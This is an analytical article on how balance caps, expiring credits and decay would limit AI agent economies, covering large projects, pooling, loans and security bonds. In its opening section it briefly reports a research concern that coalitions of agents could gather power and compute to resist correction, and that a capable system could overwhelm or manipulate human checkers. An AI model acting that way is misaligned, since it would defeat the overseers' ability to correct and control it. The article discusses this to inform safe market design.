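# What AI agent economies lose when balances are capped or decay

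## How caps, expiry and decay limit value in an agent economy

An agent economy is a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or organisation (its principal) with little supervision. Agents already pay for data, computing time and access to other software, mostly in digital dollars. Some researchers would give them a separate currency. The operator, which issues that currency and sets its rules, could then keep the market small by limiting how much value a participant can hold. It could cap balances, make credits (the units of the currency) expire, or reduce every balance slightly each month.

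If caps, expiry or decay prevent an agent from keeping what it earns, it will struggle to pay for anything large, and its principal may look for a market without those limits.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade that shows why it matters that agents can hold currency. Two people want the same holiday accommodation on the same date, and each sends an agent to book it through a third agent. The first agent gives way because it has other requests pending for its user, some of them more important. In return, the second agent pays it in the agents' currency, which the first agent saves for those requests.

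That last step, keeping unspent credits for use in a later period, is called carry-over. The bargain depends on it because the first user accepts a worse hotel now in exchange for a stronger bid later. Any rule that reduces those credits before they are spent makes giving way a worse deal.

### The case for keeping an agent economy small

The main worry in *Virtual Agent Economies* is that problems in an agent economy will spill over into the outside economy. Tomašev and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, use "permeability" to mean how much events in either economy can affect the other. They expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by default. As a precedent, they cite high-frequency share trading, in which programs respond to market signals in fractions of a second and probably set off the "flash crash" of 2010. If agents trade at that speed in ordinary money, their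 losses fall directly on people and firms outside.

Inequality is another concern. Early studies suggest that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users, so wealthier users could buy better agents and use them to gain still more wealth.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that artificial general intelligence, a system able to perform any task that humans routinely perform, may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that delegate work to each other and buy each other's skills. A group of these agents could gather enough power and computing capacity to outcompete the rest of the market, then use those resources to resist correction.

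These arguments support limits on balances to different degrees. Spillover is mainly a reason to separate agents' money from everyone else's. A cap still helps by limiting what a crash can wipe out, because if N participants may each hold at most B credits, the economy can never hold more than N × B. Inequality and concentrated power are more direct reasons to limit holdings, but an agent's power may come from its computing capacity, reputation or access to data, which a cap on credits would not limit.

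### What the two papers propose

Neither paper proposes a balance cap, an expiry date or a decay rate for an agent currency. Several of their measures come close.

The nearest thing to a cap is in the December paper's section on monopoly. Tomašev and colleagues want to prevent any agent, group of agents or company holding agents from amassing outsized power and compute. This is a limit on holdings, but they give no figure, and an operator cannot read power and compute off an account as it can a credit balance. They also suggest "strict resource quotas" for agents that cross a danger threshold, for example by monopolising computing resources, creating new agents very quickly or suddenly improving on benchmark tasks. These quotas are true caps on resources, but they apply only to agents that cross the threshold, while a balance cap applies to everyone all the time.

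The regulatory mechanism closest to decay in the same paper is a tax on "excessive or dangerous" accumulation of compute or power. If the tax recurred every month and fell on credits, it would amount to decay on balances above an exempt amount, but the paper does not go into that much detail. It also suggests small taxes on each interaction between agents to discourage spam. These are nearly the opposite of decay, which taxes credits that are held rather than spent.

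In the earlier paper, Tomašev and colleagues suggest currencies made specially for agents, to partly insulate the rest of the economy from fast agent trading. Agents might exchange these currencies for ordinary ones, under regulation and perhaps with human oversight. An operator can cap or shrink only a currency it controls, so a separate currency makes it possible to limit holdings, though it doesn't limit them by itself.

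The paper also raises the option of giving every user the same starting amount. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people with equal budgets bidding for resources until nobody preferred another person's bundle, including leftover money, to their own. Equal endowments set the opening balance but don't limit later ones. The paper mentions that credits might be "released and refreshed" at some frequency. This would be an expiry rule only if old credits lapsed when new ones arrived, which the paper doesn't specify.

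Two last ideas come from research on community currencies, the local monies that citizens' groups, firms and public bodies issue. One is to keep money circulating quickly to prevent hoarding. Decay has long been a favourite tool for this, but the paper does not mention it. The other is to forbid exchange into other currencies or set a fairly low limit on it. A limit on exchange restricts how much a participant can convert, but not how much it can hold.

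Some of the December proposals even depend on agents holding value over time. Agents would post forfeitable deposits before high-stakes tasks, and the market would reward stable long-term outcomes.

The conflict that matters most for balance limits is what Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. They want to separate the agent market from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would fetch outside data through vetted gateways, and people would check consequential outputs, such as payments or running code, before they took effect. Full separation gives the strongest protection, but the market is valuable only because it can affect the real world, and a dangerous capability could escape through any channel that makes the market useful. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that human checkers could keep up with a highly capable system that tried to overwhelm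 or manipulate them. They offer no general solution and recommend building and testing prototypes, beginning with narrow uses.

Their term "leakage" covers anything harmful that gets out. A leak of value is narrower and occurs when credits or business move to an outside venue, meaning a market or store of value beyond the operator's limits, against the intent of the rules. Insulation is meant to block such movement, while a limit on balances gives participants a reason to attempt it. The operator's position is further weakened because, according to the earlier paper, permeability is a collective property that no single actor controls. One operator can tighten its own rules but cannot stop another from opening a looser market.

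### One balance under three rules

The rules are easiest to compare as changes to a single equation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawCoin*, a proposal for an agent currency that tracks the price of computing, write an agent's treasury as:

next balance = balance + income − spending

Agents use their balances as working capital. They pay for the model calls they use to reason, so an agent that runs out of funds cannot act until someone adds more.

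A balance cap, B, cuts the result off at a ceiling:

next balance = the smaller of B and (balance + income − spending)

When a payment would push an agent's balance above the cap, the operator can refuse the payment, or let it through and take the surplus.

An expiring credit becomes worthless a fixed time after issue, so the operator has to track the age of credits as well as their number:

next balance = balance + income − spending − unspent credits that reach their expiry date

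An agent that spends its oldest credits first loses the fewest to expiry, and one that spends all its credits before they expire loses none.

Decay, also known as demurrage, removes a fraction δ of every held balance each period:

next balance = (1 − δ) × balance + income − spending

In this example, an agent starts with 1,000 credits, earns 100 at the end of each month and spends nothing because it is saving for a purchase. The settings are arbitrary: a cap of 1,200 credits, expiry three months after issue, and decay of 5% a month.

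| Month | No limit | Cap of 1,200 | Expiry after 3 months | Decay of 5% a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,050 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,098 |
| 3 | 1,300 | 1,200 | 300 | 1,143 |
| 4 | 1,400 | 1,200 | 300 | 1,185 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 300 | 1,226 |
| 6 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 300 | 1,265 |

After six months, the agent has lost 400 credits under the cap, about 335 under decay and 1,300 under expiry. The expiry column drops sharply in month three because the original 1,000 credits expire together. After that, each new 100 credits arrives as an older 100 expires. Without income, the agent would still have all 1,000 starting credits under the cap, 735 under decay and none under expiry.

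Other settings would put the columns in a different order, but all three rules limit how much a steady saver can hold at any setting. Under expiry, the ceiling is the monthly saving times the life of a credit, here 100 × 3 = 300. Under decay, the balance stops growing once the monthly charge equals the monthly saving, which happens at 100 ÷ 0.05 = 2,000. An agent that saves ten times as much can hold ten times as much under either of these rules, whereas the cap sets the same limit for every agent. Decay alone therefore does little to directly help an operator who mainly fears one very large participant.

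The cap applies per participant, so a principal with ten agents can hold 10 × B unless the operator knows that all ten belong to it. Splitting a balance gains nothing under decay, because each part loses the same proportion. Both Tomašev papers call for identity checks that would help enforce a cap. The earlier one discusses credentials that prove an account belongs to a unique human, and the later one proposes tying each agent to its owner's verified legal identity.

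The effect of decay also depends on reissue, which returns removed credits to participants. Zhang, Basescu and Ford (2020), in *Economic Principles of PoPCoin, a Democratic Time-based Cryptocurrency*, combine the two in a currency whose participants must all be real humans. At regular intervals the system multiplies all balances by 1 − α, where α corresponds to δ, and then issues the same number of new coins to each person. If membership is constant, the new coins exactly replace the removed ones. Suppose the average balance is 1,000 coins and α is 5%. Someone with the average balance loses 50 coins and gets 50 back, while someone with 10,000 loses 500 and gets the same 50. Everyone holds at least 50 coins immediately after each issue, which puts an upper bound on inequality.

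These are theoretical results for a currency that had not launched. The paper is sympathetic to decay but concedes that its charge, which falls on money and not on other wealth, may make other currencies and assets more attractive to hold, moving some value elsewhere. Lin and Lin (2026), in *RSDM*, also argue for decay, proposing a redeemable, self-decaying, commodity-backed token as a worldwide medium of exchange for an economy in which AI agents allocate capital.

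### How much agents pay each other now

The best public data on agent payments come from x402, a protocol for attaching payments to ordinary web requests. A program requests a resource, the server replies with a price, and the program repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary called a facilitator then records the transfer on a blockchain and covers the transaction fee. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, a study for the analytics firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counted 198.9 million settlements across three blockchains since May 2025, totalling about $52.7 million, or roughly 26 cents each.

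Much of this is not trade between agents. Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers, which left $25.62 million. Scripts and agents leave identical records, so he used two tests to bound the agents' share. The permissive test counts any payer whose payments average under a dollar and vary in amount, and it puts the share at 7.5%, or about $1.9 million. The strict test also requires months of sustained activity, plus either an entry in a public agent registry or payments to more than one seller, and it puts the share at 0.6%, or about $150,000. He estimates that agents have moved only $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. He notes that both tests may miss agents that repeatedly buy one service at a fixed price.

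*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result by a different method. It traces 136.7 million settlements, worth $44.1 million, over the 280 days to June 2026 on Base, a blockchain that carries much of the x402 traffic. About 21% of the settlements were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed inside clusters of linked wallets, some of which may be legitimate platforms moving their customers' funds. Independent activity was worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The range is wide because most of the remaining money went to recipients the researchers could not identify.

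At this scale, a balance cap of any plausible size would rarely bind. Ling and colleagues found median lifetime revenue of $3.96 among sellers in the main x402 catalogue that had ever received a payment. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 11.64 million settlements on Base over 30 days, worth $639,049 in total, or less than $8 for each of 84,314 sellers. That average hides the largest accounts. The analytics firm Chainalysis found that payments above $1 make up 95% of the value moving through x402, according to Roy in *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*. A cap would affect those few large accounts first, and an unknown number of them belong to operators circulating their own money.

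Agents today trade in outside money, so there is no special currency to cap. Hodge found that 99.6% of x402 value settled in USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token that tracks the dollar). Tomašev and colleagues expected this permeable arrangement to emerge by default.

### Wallet controls limit spending

Companies that supply wallets for agents set limits, nearly always on the spending term of the balance equation. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, announced wallets for agents in August 2026, with guardrails that Fortune (2026) described as optional. In *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, Papper explains that a person or firm keeps the money in an Account Wallet and creates Virtual Wallets for its agents, each with an allowance, a list of approved sellers and a maximum transaction size. He gives the example of a budget of $100 a week per employee for AI services. If an agent needs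 more, an administrator can raise the limit or approve a one-off top-up. He describes no ceiling on the Account Wallet. Most of this was not yet available at the announcement, when customers could only claim a wallet name, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026).

Amazon Web Services (AWS) released its agent payments for general use on 18 August, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026). Agents spend through sessions. A sample in AWS's *Create a payment session* gives an agent $100 to spend within 60 minutes, after which the service refuses further payments. Unlike an expiring credit, the unspent dollars stay in the wallet when the session ends, and the principal can open a new session a minute later. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists controls that agent wallets should have, including spending caps, time limits, asset restrictions and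 thresholds for human approval, but it does not list a limit on holdings.

A small allowance can limit an agent much as a small cap would, since the agent cannot save for a purchase larger than its budget. The principal loses no money, however, and can approve the large purchase directly, though the agent has to wait while someone reviews the request. A cap, an expiry date or decay would take value from the principal, and no wallet described here does that. The losses from such rules are therefore mostly in the future, and most of the evidence about them comes from economic theory, simulations, artificial currencies in computing and the history of human money.

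## Paying for large and long projects

A limit on balances matters most when a purchase is large compared with what the buyer earns in a month. Payments between agents are mostly worth cents, but some agent work is expensive. In 2026 GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent in the programming language Rust, and the new version has more than 800,000 lines. Stephen Toub, a Microsoft engineer, estimated that the rewrite took about $120,000 of AI use and roughly three weeks of his own time (Engineer's Codex, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, 2026). In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), Toub writes that a rewrite this size was not affordable before agents.

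Suppose an agent saves 10,000 credits a month towards a project costing 120,000. Nobody appears to have paid for a project like that in a capped or decaying agent currency, so we can only calculate what each rule would do.

### What one saver can gather

With no limit, the agent has the money in 12 months.

A cap of 20,000 credits stops it after two. Saving for longer or earning more does not help, because the ceiling is B.

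If credits expire T months after issue and the agent saves s each month, it can accumulate at most s × T. It therefore needs credits that last at least 12 months. If they last exactly 12, it has to buy before the first 10,000 lapse in month 13. This slightly overstates what the agent can save, because it assumes that credits are new when the agent earns them. A 12-month credit that has already been in other accounts for four months has only eight left.

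Decay takes more working out. After n months, the latest 10,000 is still whole, the 10,000 before it has shrunk once, and the first has shrunk n − 1 times. The balance is therefore:

s × [1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … + (1 − δ)^(n − 1)] = s(1 − (1 − δ)^n)/δ

As n grows, (1 − δ)^n falls towards zero, so the balance creeps up towards s/δ without reaching it. Setting the balance equal to the project's cost, K, and solving for n gives the time needed:

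n = ln(1 − δK/s) / ln(1 − δ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and n rounds up to a whole month. The formula has an answer only when K is below the ceiling.

| Monthly decay | Ceiling | Months to reach 120,000 | Total paid in | Lost to decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12 | 120,000 | 0 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 13 | 130,000 | 7,500 |
| 2% | 500,000 | 14 | 140,000 | 16,800 |
| 5% | 200,000 | 18 | 180,000 | 59,400 |
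| 8% | 125,000 | 39 | 390,000 | 269,800 |
| 10% | 100,000 | Never | – | – |

As the decay rate rises, the loss grows slowly at first and then very fast. At 5%, the agent waits an extra six months and loses about half the project's price. At 8%, the highest balance it can reach is only just above the price, so it needs more than three years to save enough and loses more than twice the price along the way.

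If a project would take N months of saving without decay, an agent whose balance decays at a monthly rate δ can never save enough for it when N × δ is 1 or more. A rate of 1% a month has only a mild effect on a project that would take 12 months of saving, but it rules out any project that would take 100 months or more.

Reissuing the removed credits may recover some of the loss. If the operator shares them equally, each participant receives δ times the average balance every month. An agent that saves this share raises its ceiling from s/δ to s/δ plus the average balance. At 10% decay, our saver could then afford the project only if the average participant held more than 20,000 credits. With reissue, the 59,400 credits lost at 5% decay go to other participants, so the economy as a whole keeps them, but it still loses six months of the project's benefits.

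Decay and caps make it hard to fund long projects in advance. Suppose an agent receives a grant of 120,000 credits to cover 12 monthly bills of 10,000. If the balance decays by 5% a month, the agent can pay nine bills but has less than 2,000 credits left when the tenth arrives. It would need about 170,000 at the start to pay all 12. Under a 20,000 cap, it could not accept the grant.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues hope that agent economies will support some large, long projects. They describe "mission economies", markets that would direct huge amounts of computing towards problems such as climate change and pandemics. They also imagine research agents paying other agents for access to experiments, simulators and private data. An economy that limits balances needs some way for participants to fund projects that none of them can save for alone.

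### Pooling

Under a 20,000 cap, at least six agents must combine to pay 120,000. A shared account could not hold the money unless the operator exempted it from the cap. Otherwise, the agents have to pay the supplier at the same moment from their separate accounts, and the supplier needs somewhere to hold the full 120,000.

If coordination were free, pooling would completely make up for a cap. Six agents that each save 10,000 credits a month can together pay for a 120,000-credit project every two months, or six a year, which is as many as they could pay for separately with no cap. Pooling also helps under decay, because agents hold credits for less time before spending them. At 10% decay a month, one agent saving alone never reaches 120,000, but two saving together get there in nine months.

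Agreeing on who pays is harder. Suppose a project needs six agents to pay for it and produces something everyone can use, such as an open dataset. If ten agents would benefit, each would rather be one of the four that do not pay. This is free riding, and it can stop a project that all ten want. If there are only six possible contributors, none can free ride, because the project fails if any of them refuses. But this gives each agent a veto, and the last to agree can demand a larger share of the benefits.

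Software can solve part of this. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose smart contracts, programs that release a payment only after a task passes its checks. A similar contract could wait until all six agents had committed before taking any credits, so no agent would risk paying into a project that never started. The group could also restrict the result to those who paid, but if the result can be copied for free, excluding others wastes some of its value.

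Pooling is also hard to reconcile with the reasons for having a cap. The same paper recommends that overseers watch for groups of agents that accumulate resources and coordinate more and more closely, because such a group could become the "patchwork" general intelligence that it warns about. Because a cap makes group finance routine, overseers would have many more coalitions to examine, nearly all of them harmless.

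### Savings clubs

People without access to banks have long used rotating savings and credit associations, or roscas, to save for large expenses. At each meeting, every member pays a fixed sum into a pot and one member takes the whole pot. The meetings continue until each member has had a turn.

*The Economics of Rotating Savings and Credit Associations* (Besley, Coate and Loury, 1990) gives the example of 20 people who each want a $100 bicycle and can save $5 a month. If they save separately, they all wait 20 months. If they pool the $100 they save each month and draw lots for it, one person gets a bicycle every month. Only the last person drawn waits the full 20 months, and the average member gets a bicycle about ten months sooner. Separate saving is wasteful when something can't be bought in pieces, because each person's money sits idle until they have the full price.

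A savings club is worth more in a decaying currency because idle money shrinks. Twelve agents could each contribute 10,000 credits a month, with a different member each month taking the 120,000 and spending it the same day. The credits hardly decay because they are spent so quickly. Members wait 6.5 months on average, compared with 18 months for an agent saving alone at 5% monthly decay. At 10%, an agent saving alone never reaches 120,000, but the club still pays for all 12 projects in a year. The club also works with expiring credits, even if they last only a month.

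A cap is a bigger problem, because the winner cannot receive a pot of 120,000 into an account limited to 20,000. The members would have to pay the winner's supplier directly.

Clubs can also let members bid for early turns. In the bicycle example, the first to receive the pot might agree to pay $6 a month and the last only $4. Besley and colleagues find that drawing lots is better than bidding when members are identical, and that it can sometimes leave members better off on average, judged before the draw, than a perfect credit market would. The published version, *The economics of rotating savings and credit associations* (Besley, Coate and Loury, 1993), adds that lots need not be better when members differ. Agents whose projects differ greatly in urgency would probably prefer to bid.

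These results assume that nobody defaults, and default is the obvious danger. An agent that wins the first pot has paid in 10,000, received 120,000 and still owes 110,000. Human clubs deal with this by recruiting people who know one another, so that a defaulter loses standing in the community and cannot join another club. Besley and colleagues contrast these social ties with the anonymity of markets. An agent's owner can delete it and start a new copy under another name, so exclusion works only if identity checks tie every agent to its owner.

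A savings club might also be flagged for collusion. Tomašev and colleagues would treat money moving in a circle as one possible sign of collusion, and a club's money moves this way every month.

### Borrowing from lenders who are capped too

Borrowing lets an agent start its project at once, and it works well in an economy with decay and no cap. An agent that borrows 120,000 at zero interest, spends it immediately and repays 10,000 a month clears the debt in 12 months. Saving the same amount alone at 5% decay would take 18 months. Some lenders might accept zero interest, because credits left in their own accounts would lose 5% a month. They would gain by lending as long as they expected to lose less than that to default.

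Decay therefore strictly limits only what an agent can pay for from its own savings. A trustworthy agent can borrow to get past that limit wherever a loan market exists, but Besley and colleagues observe that credit markets are missing in many places where economists would expect them to solve this problem.

Under a 20,000 cap, a borrower that puts 20,000 of its own into a 120,000 project needs five lenders, each willing to lend its full balance. The lenders will have trouble getting their money back, because a lender that keeps saving 10,000 a month reaches the cap again in two months and then has no room for repayments unless it spends.

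The operator also has to decide whether a loan counts towards the lender's balance. If it doesn't, an agent can lend 20,000 credits, refill its account and lend again. After five rounds it is owed 100,000 credits and can hold another 20,000, six times the wealth the cap was supposed to allow. If loans do count, an agent that lends 20,000 can't hold any other credits until the borrower repays, not even those it needs to pay for its own model calls. Few agents would lend on those terms, and the operator would lose one of the main ways to pay for large projects.

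### Paying in stages

GitHub's team made the rewrite in 128 pull requests (separate batches of code) over about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). If the $120,000 cost was spread evenly, that is about $8,300 a week, or $940 for each pull request. An agent with enough income could pay such bills as they arrived and stay well below a 20,000 cap.

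Our saver could do it too, more slowly. With 10,000 credits a month, it could pay for ten or eleven batches at a time and finish in a year. Saving first would take more than 15 months even in an economy without limits, with 12 months to save the money and more than three for the work. The saver would lose almost nothing to decay, because each month's credits would go straight to the supplier.

For this project, then, the ceilings hardly matter. But the rewrite was easy to divide. The team replaced one component at a time in the live code and shipped 135 releases, so each stage left a working product. Engineer's Codex notes that rewrites suit agents because the old program serves as the specification for the new one. The buyer can also check each piece against the old program, which makes it easier to pay in stages. With a new product, it is often unclear what the finished version should do,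 and even less clear whether a third of it is worth a third of the price.

Some purchases, such as the bicycle, can't be split into smaller ones, and others can be split only if the buyer accepts slow progress. The developers of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, rewrote about 535,000 lines in 11 days with dozens of agents working in parallel. A 120,000-credit job spread over 11 days costs nearly 11,000 credits a day, more than our saver puts aside in a month.

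Paying in stages also weakens the buyer's position. After nine stages the buyer has spent 90,000 credits on something that may be useless until it is complete, and the supplier can ask for more money to finish. A fixed-price contract prevents this if someone can enforce it. The buyer may also run out of money, and a cap limits how much it can save for a bad month.

### Money from the principal

The simplest objection to the argument so far is that agents don't need to save, because the people and firms behind them already have money. Copilot, for example, did not save up for its own rewrite.

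PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) makes this case for companies, arguing that an agent needs permission to spend, while the firm keeps its cash in one place and sets rules for each purchase, much as with Cloudflare's wallets. Consumer products already work in a similar way. Wagman's *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) explains that a human has to approve every purchase made with ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026. She expects people to eventually approve an instruction once and leave the individual purchases to the agent. Google's payment protocol already uses signed "mandates" to record what a user asked for and approved.

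If an agent's own balance is always close to zero, a cap never limits it and decay has almost nothing to reduce. The 120,000 stays in the principal's bank account until the bill arrives. Current spending is consistent with this. Companies pay for large AI projects from ordinary budgets, and Hodge estimates that agents would need between eleven months and two years to move the amount of GitHub's one bill through x402.

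The argument fits less well when agents earn money. The blockchain Base now lets agents receive funds as well as transfer and spend them, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Gain Wallet Access on Base* in November 2026. In the hotel example, too, the agent that gave way earned its credits inside the agent economy and needed to keep them there. A principal could withdraw such earnings and send them back when the agent had something to buy, but this raises the more serious problem.

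Every top-up or withdrawal crosses the boundary that the separate currency was meant to create. Tomašev and colleagues would allow regulated exchange partly so that principals could buy a computing budget for their agents. With a 20,000 cap, a principal needs six top-ups to pay for a 120,000-credit project. The cap still limits what a crash could destroy on any one day, but a principal that refills the account six times can lose 120,000 over the year.

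Free exchange does even more damage to the other aims. Equal starting budgets do little to keep agents equal if a rich principal can add credits whenever it likes. A principal can also avoid nearly all the decay by withdrawing its agent's earnings each evening, keeping them in a bank and returning them on the day of a purchase.

An operator can prevent this by restricting exchange. If principals could convert only 10,000 credits' worth a month, they would fund the project no faster than our saver, and the ceilings would matter again. So how much harm a balance limit does depends heavily on the limit on exchange. Open exchange lets large projects go ahead but leaves the agent economy poorly insulated. Tightening it improves the insulation, but participants then have to rely on pooling, clubs, loans and stages.

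Human checks on each exchange would fall in between, and might work for a few large projects at the price of some delay.

### Security deposits

Agents may also need a large balance they never intend to spend. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to post a deposit, or bond, before high-stakes tasks. The bond would sit in escrow, an account that neither side controls. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the bond would go to an insurance pool or to whoever suffered the harm.

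An agent cannot post a bond larger than the balance it is allowed to hold. If it causes 120,000 credits of harm under a 20,000-credit cap, the victim recovers at most a sixth. A smaller bond also deters less. If an agent expects a 50% chance of being caught, misconduct costs it an average of 10,000 credits from a 20,000-credit bond, so the bond deters only misconduct worth less than 10,000. An agent that is caught would also lose its reputation and perhaps its right to trade, which could easily matter more than the bond to a profitable agent. But a new agent has less to lose in these ways, and bonds are most useful for agents with no record.

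In practice the limit is below B. An agent that puts its whole balance in escrow has no credits left to cover its running costs, and one that takes three risky jobs at once has to divide the same credits among them.

Decay makes things worse if it applies to money in escrow. At 5% a month, a bond of 20,000 credits shrinks to about 10,800 after a year. Keeping it at 20,000 costs the agent 1,000 credits a month, or 12,000 over the year. This is a heavy charge for an agent that does nothing wrong, and it grows with the length of the job.

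Even if a cap restricts agents to small jobs, those jobs can cause losses much larger than the payment. *Quantifying Trust* (2026), a proposal for managing financial risk from agents, points out that users often have to give an agent access to funds, code or passwords before they can check its work, which means risking a potentially large loss for a limited gain. An agent that earns 50 credits for fixing a bug can delete a database worth far more. A modest bond is still enough for many tasks. Wagman's example of a purchase that goes wrong is a $5,000 family holiday with flights on the wrong weekend, which a 20,000 bond would easily cover.

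One failure can also harm many people at once. In the scheme proposed by *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a company that provides an agent registers a promise, for example that its email assistant will write only to people on a given list. The company deposits collateral in escrow before anyone uses the agent. A user who thinks the agent has broken the promise files a challenge, a verifier checks the record of the agent's actions, and the escrow pays valid claims from whatever reserve is available. If each claim paid 500 credits, a provider with a reserve of 20,000 could pay 40 claims. A faulty update to an assistant with thousands of users could produce far more than that in an afternoon.

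Construction firms handle a similar problem by buying performance bonds rather than holding cash. With a performance bond, an insurer promises to pay if the builder fails to finish. *Quantifying Trust* proposes adapting this to agents by combining fees held in escrow, collateral from the provider and cover from an underwriter. But an insurer has to hold large reserves, which a cap forbids. Covering a 120,000-credit risk within the agent economy would take at least six underwriters with balances at the cap. The operator could exempt insurers from the cap, which would make them the largest holders of credits in the market, or let principals buy cover from outside.

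An agent could also pledge something other than credits. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests bonds made of computing time, which an agent would forfeit if it broke a contract or lost its certification. The proposal also includes budget ceilings that depend on an agent's tier, so spending limits and deposits can at least be designed together. A cap on credits would not limit a bond in computing time. But such bonds would give agents a reason to stockpile the resource that matters most, which an operator worried about concentrated power might not want.

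The remaining possibility is to hold the principal liable. Under existing US law, agents cannot be held legally responsible for losses (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, 2026), so a victim already has to seek payment from a person or company. But Wagman notes that no rule clearly decides who bears the loss when an agent stays within its spending limit but misunderstands what its user wanted.

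*The Agent Economy* (2026) recommends relying at first on sponsors, the people or firms that create or run agents, and gradually moving towards insurance and agents' own stakes. A low cap would prevent that move, because neither the stakes nor insurers inside the economy could grow large enough. *The Agent Economy* also warns that sponsors who are liable for their agents control them tightly, which limits what the agents can do. An operator that wanted a small market might count that as an advantage.

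## Trades missed because buyers run short or sellers are full

Balance limits also affect small purchases. An agent cannot know exactly when it will next need to buy something or be paid, so it keeps some credits in reserve. Running out is especially serious for an agent because without credits it cannot buy the model calls it needs to earn more.

Prepaid model calls are a poor substitute for credits because an agent cannot give them to another agent or use them with a different vendor, as Li and colleagues point out. The price of computing also changes, so a buffer held in dollars has to cover price rises as well as unexpected needs.

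A cap limits how much an agent can hold in reserve, and decay shrinks that reserve over time. Nobody appears to have measured how many trades either rule prevents in a market of AI agents, so the figures below come from simple models and from research on human money.

### A cap in the simplest market

Suppose every purchase costs one credit and agents meet in random pairs, one as buyer and the other as seller. A trade goes ahead if the buyer has at least one credit and the seller has room for one more. Every agent is as likely to buy as to sell, and the operator has issued enough credits for the average agent to hold B/2.

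Over time, balances in this market spread out until equal numbers of agents hold each balance from 0 to B credits. An agent moves from 3 credits to 4 when it sells and from 4 to 3 when it buys. Because the average balance is B/2, buyers with no credits are as common as sellers at the cap, so the two moves are equally likely. If more agents held 4 credits than 3, more would move down than up until the numbers matched. The same is true of every other pair of neighbouring balances.

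There are B + 1 possible balances, so a fraction 1/(B + 1) of buyers have nothing to spend and the same fraction of sellers are full. The buyer can pay with probability B/(B + 1), and the seller can accept with the same probability. A trade therefore succeeds with probability:

(B/(B + 1))²

A market with the same number of credits and no cap is a useful comparison. *Liquidity in Credit Networks* (Dandekar, Goel and colleagues, 2010) derives the failure rate for an ordinary currency as a benchmark for networks whose members pay with their own IOUs. If n agents trade at random and share C credits, a payment fails with probability (n − 1)/(C + n − 1), which is about 1/(1 + average balance) in a large market.

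| Cap (B) | Average balance | Trades lost with the cap | Trades lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 36% | 33% |
| 9 | 4.5 | 19% | 18% |
| 99 | 49.5 | 2% | 2% |

Removing the cap hardly helps if the number of credits stays the same. Sellers are then never full, but some agents pile up credits, leaving more of the others with none. Most of the loss comes from the low average balance.

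With a cap, the operator can't keep reducing missed trades by raising the average balance. Without one, it could issue 45 credits per agent and lose about 2% of trades. With a cap of 9 credits, the best average is 4.5. At an average of about 7.2, a third of agents would be full at any moment and more than a third of trades would fail.

B is measured in purchases here, so the share of trades missed depends on the size of the cap relative to a typical price. The average x402 payment is about 26 cents, according to Hodge's figures. If every payment were that size, a $26 cap would cover about 100 payments and prevent about 2% of trades. In a market where a typical purchase is 2,000 credits, a 20,000-credit cap would cover 10 purchases and prevent 17% of trades.

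### Unequal and bursty needs

The formula assumes that the buyer needs one particular seller. If any seller will do, the buyer can go to the next one with room under the cap, and a trade is lost only when the buyer's balance is empty. The loss at a cap of 9 then falls from 19% to 10%. An agent buying standard computing time can probably use any seller, while one that needs a particular private dataset cannot.

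Agents miss more trades when their chances to buy and sell are unequal. Suppose an agent gets two chances to sell for every chance to buy. Each balance is then twice as likely as the one below it, and the agent is full half the time, whether the cap is 9 credits or 99. It has to turn away half its sales because it cannot keep earning two credits for each one it spends. An agent that gets two chances to buy for every chance to sell is empty half the time. Raising the cap barely helps such specialists. They need a way to move credits to and from their principals.

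A cap blocks more trades when demand comes in bursts. When sales and purchases arrive independently, they mostly cancel out, and after 100 trades an agent is typically about 10 credits up or down. An agent that has to make ten purchases before it can sell anything is down 10 credits after just ten trades. If every trade were for three credits, a cap of 9 would work like a cap of 3, and the loss would rise from 19% to 44%. Operators of shared computing systems found that demand does tend to come in bursts.

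### When agents choose their own ceiling

Computer scientists have studied buffers like these in scrip systems, which use an artificial currency to share out work or resources. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) models a system in which an agent that wants a job done must have one unit of scrip. Any agent able to do the job may volunteer, and the system picks one at random. The work takes that agent a little effort and brings the buyer a larger benefit.

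Kash and colleagues show that there is a stable outcome in which each agent volunteers only while its balance is below its own threshold. An extra unit of scrip is useful only on the day the agent would otherwise have run out. With a large balance, that day is so far off that the future purchase does not justify working now.

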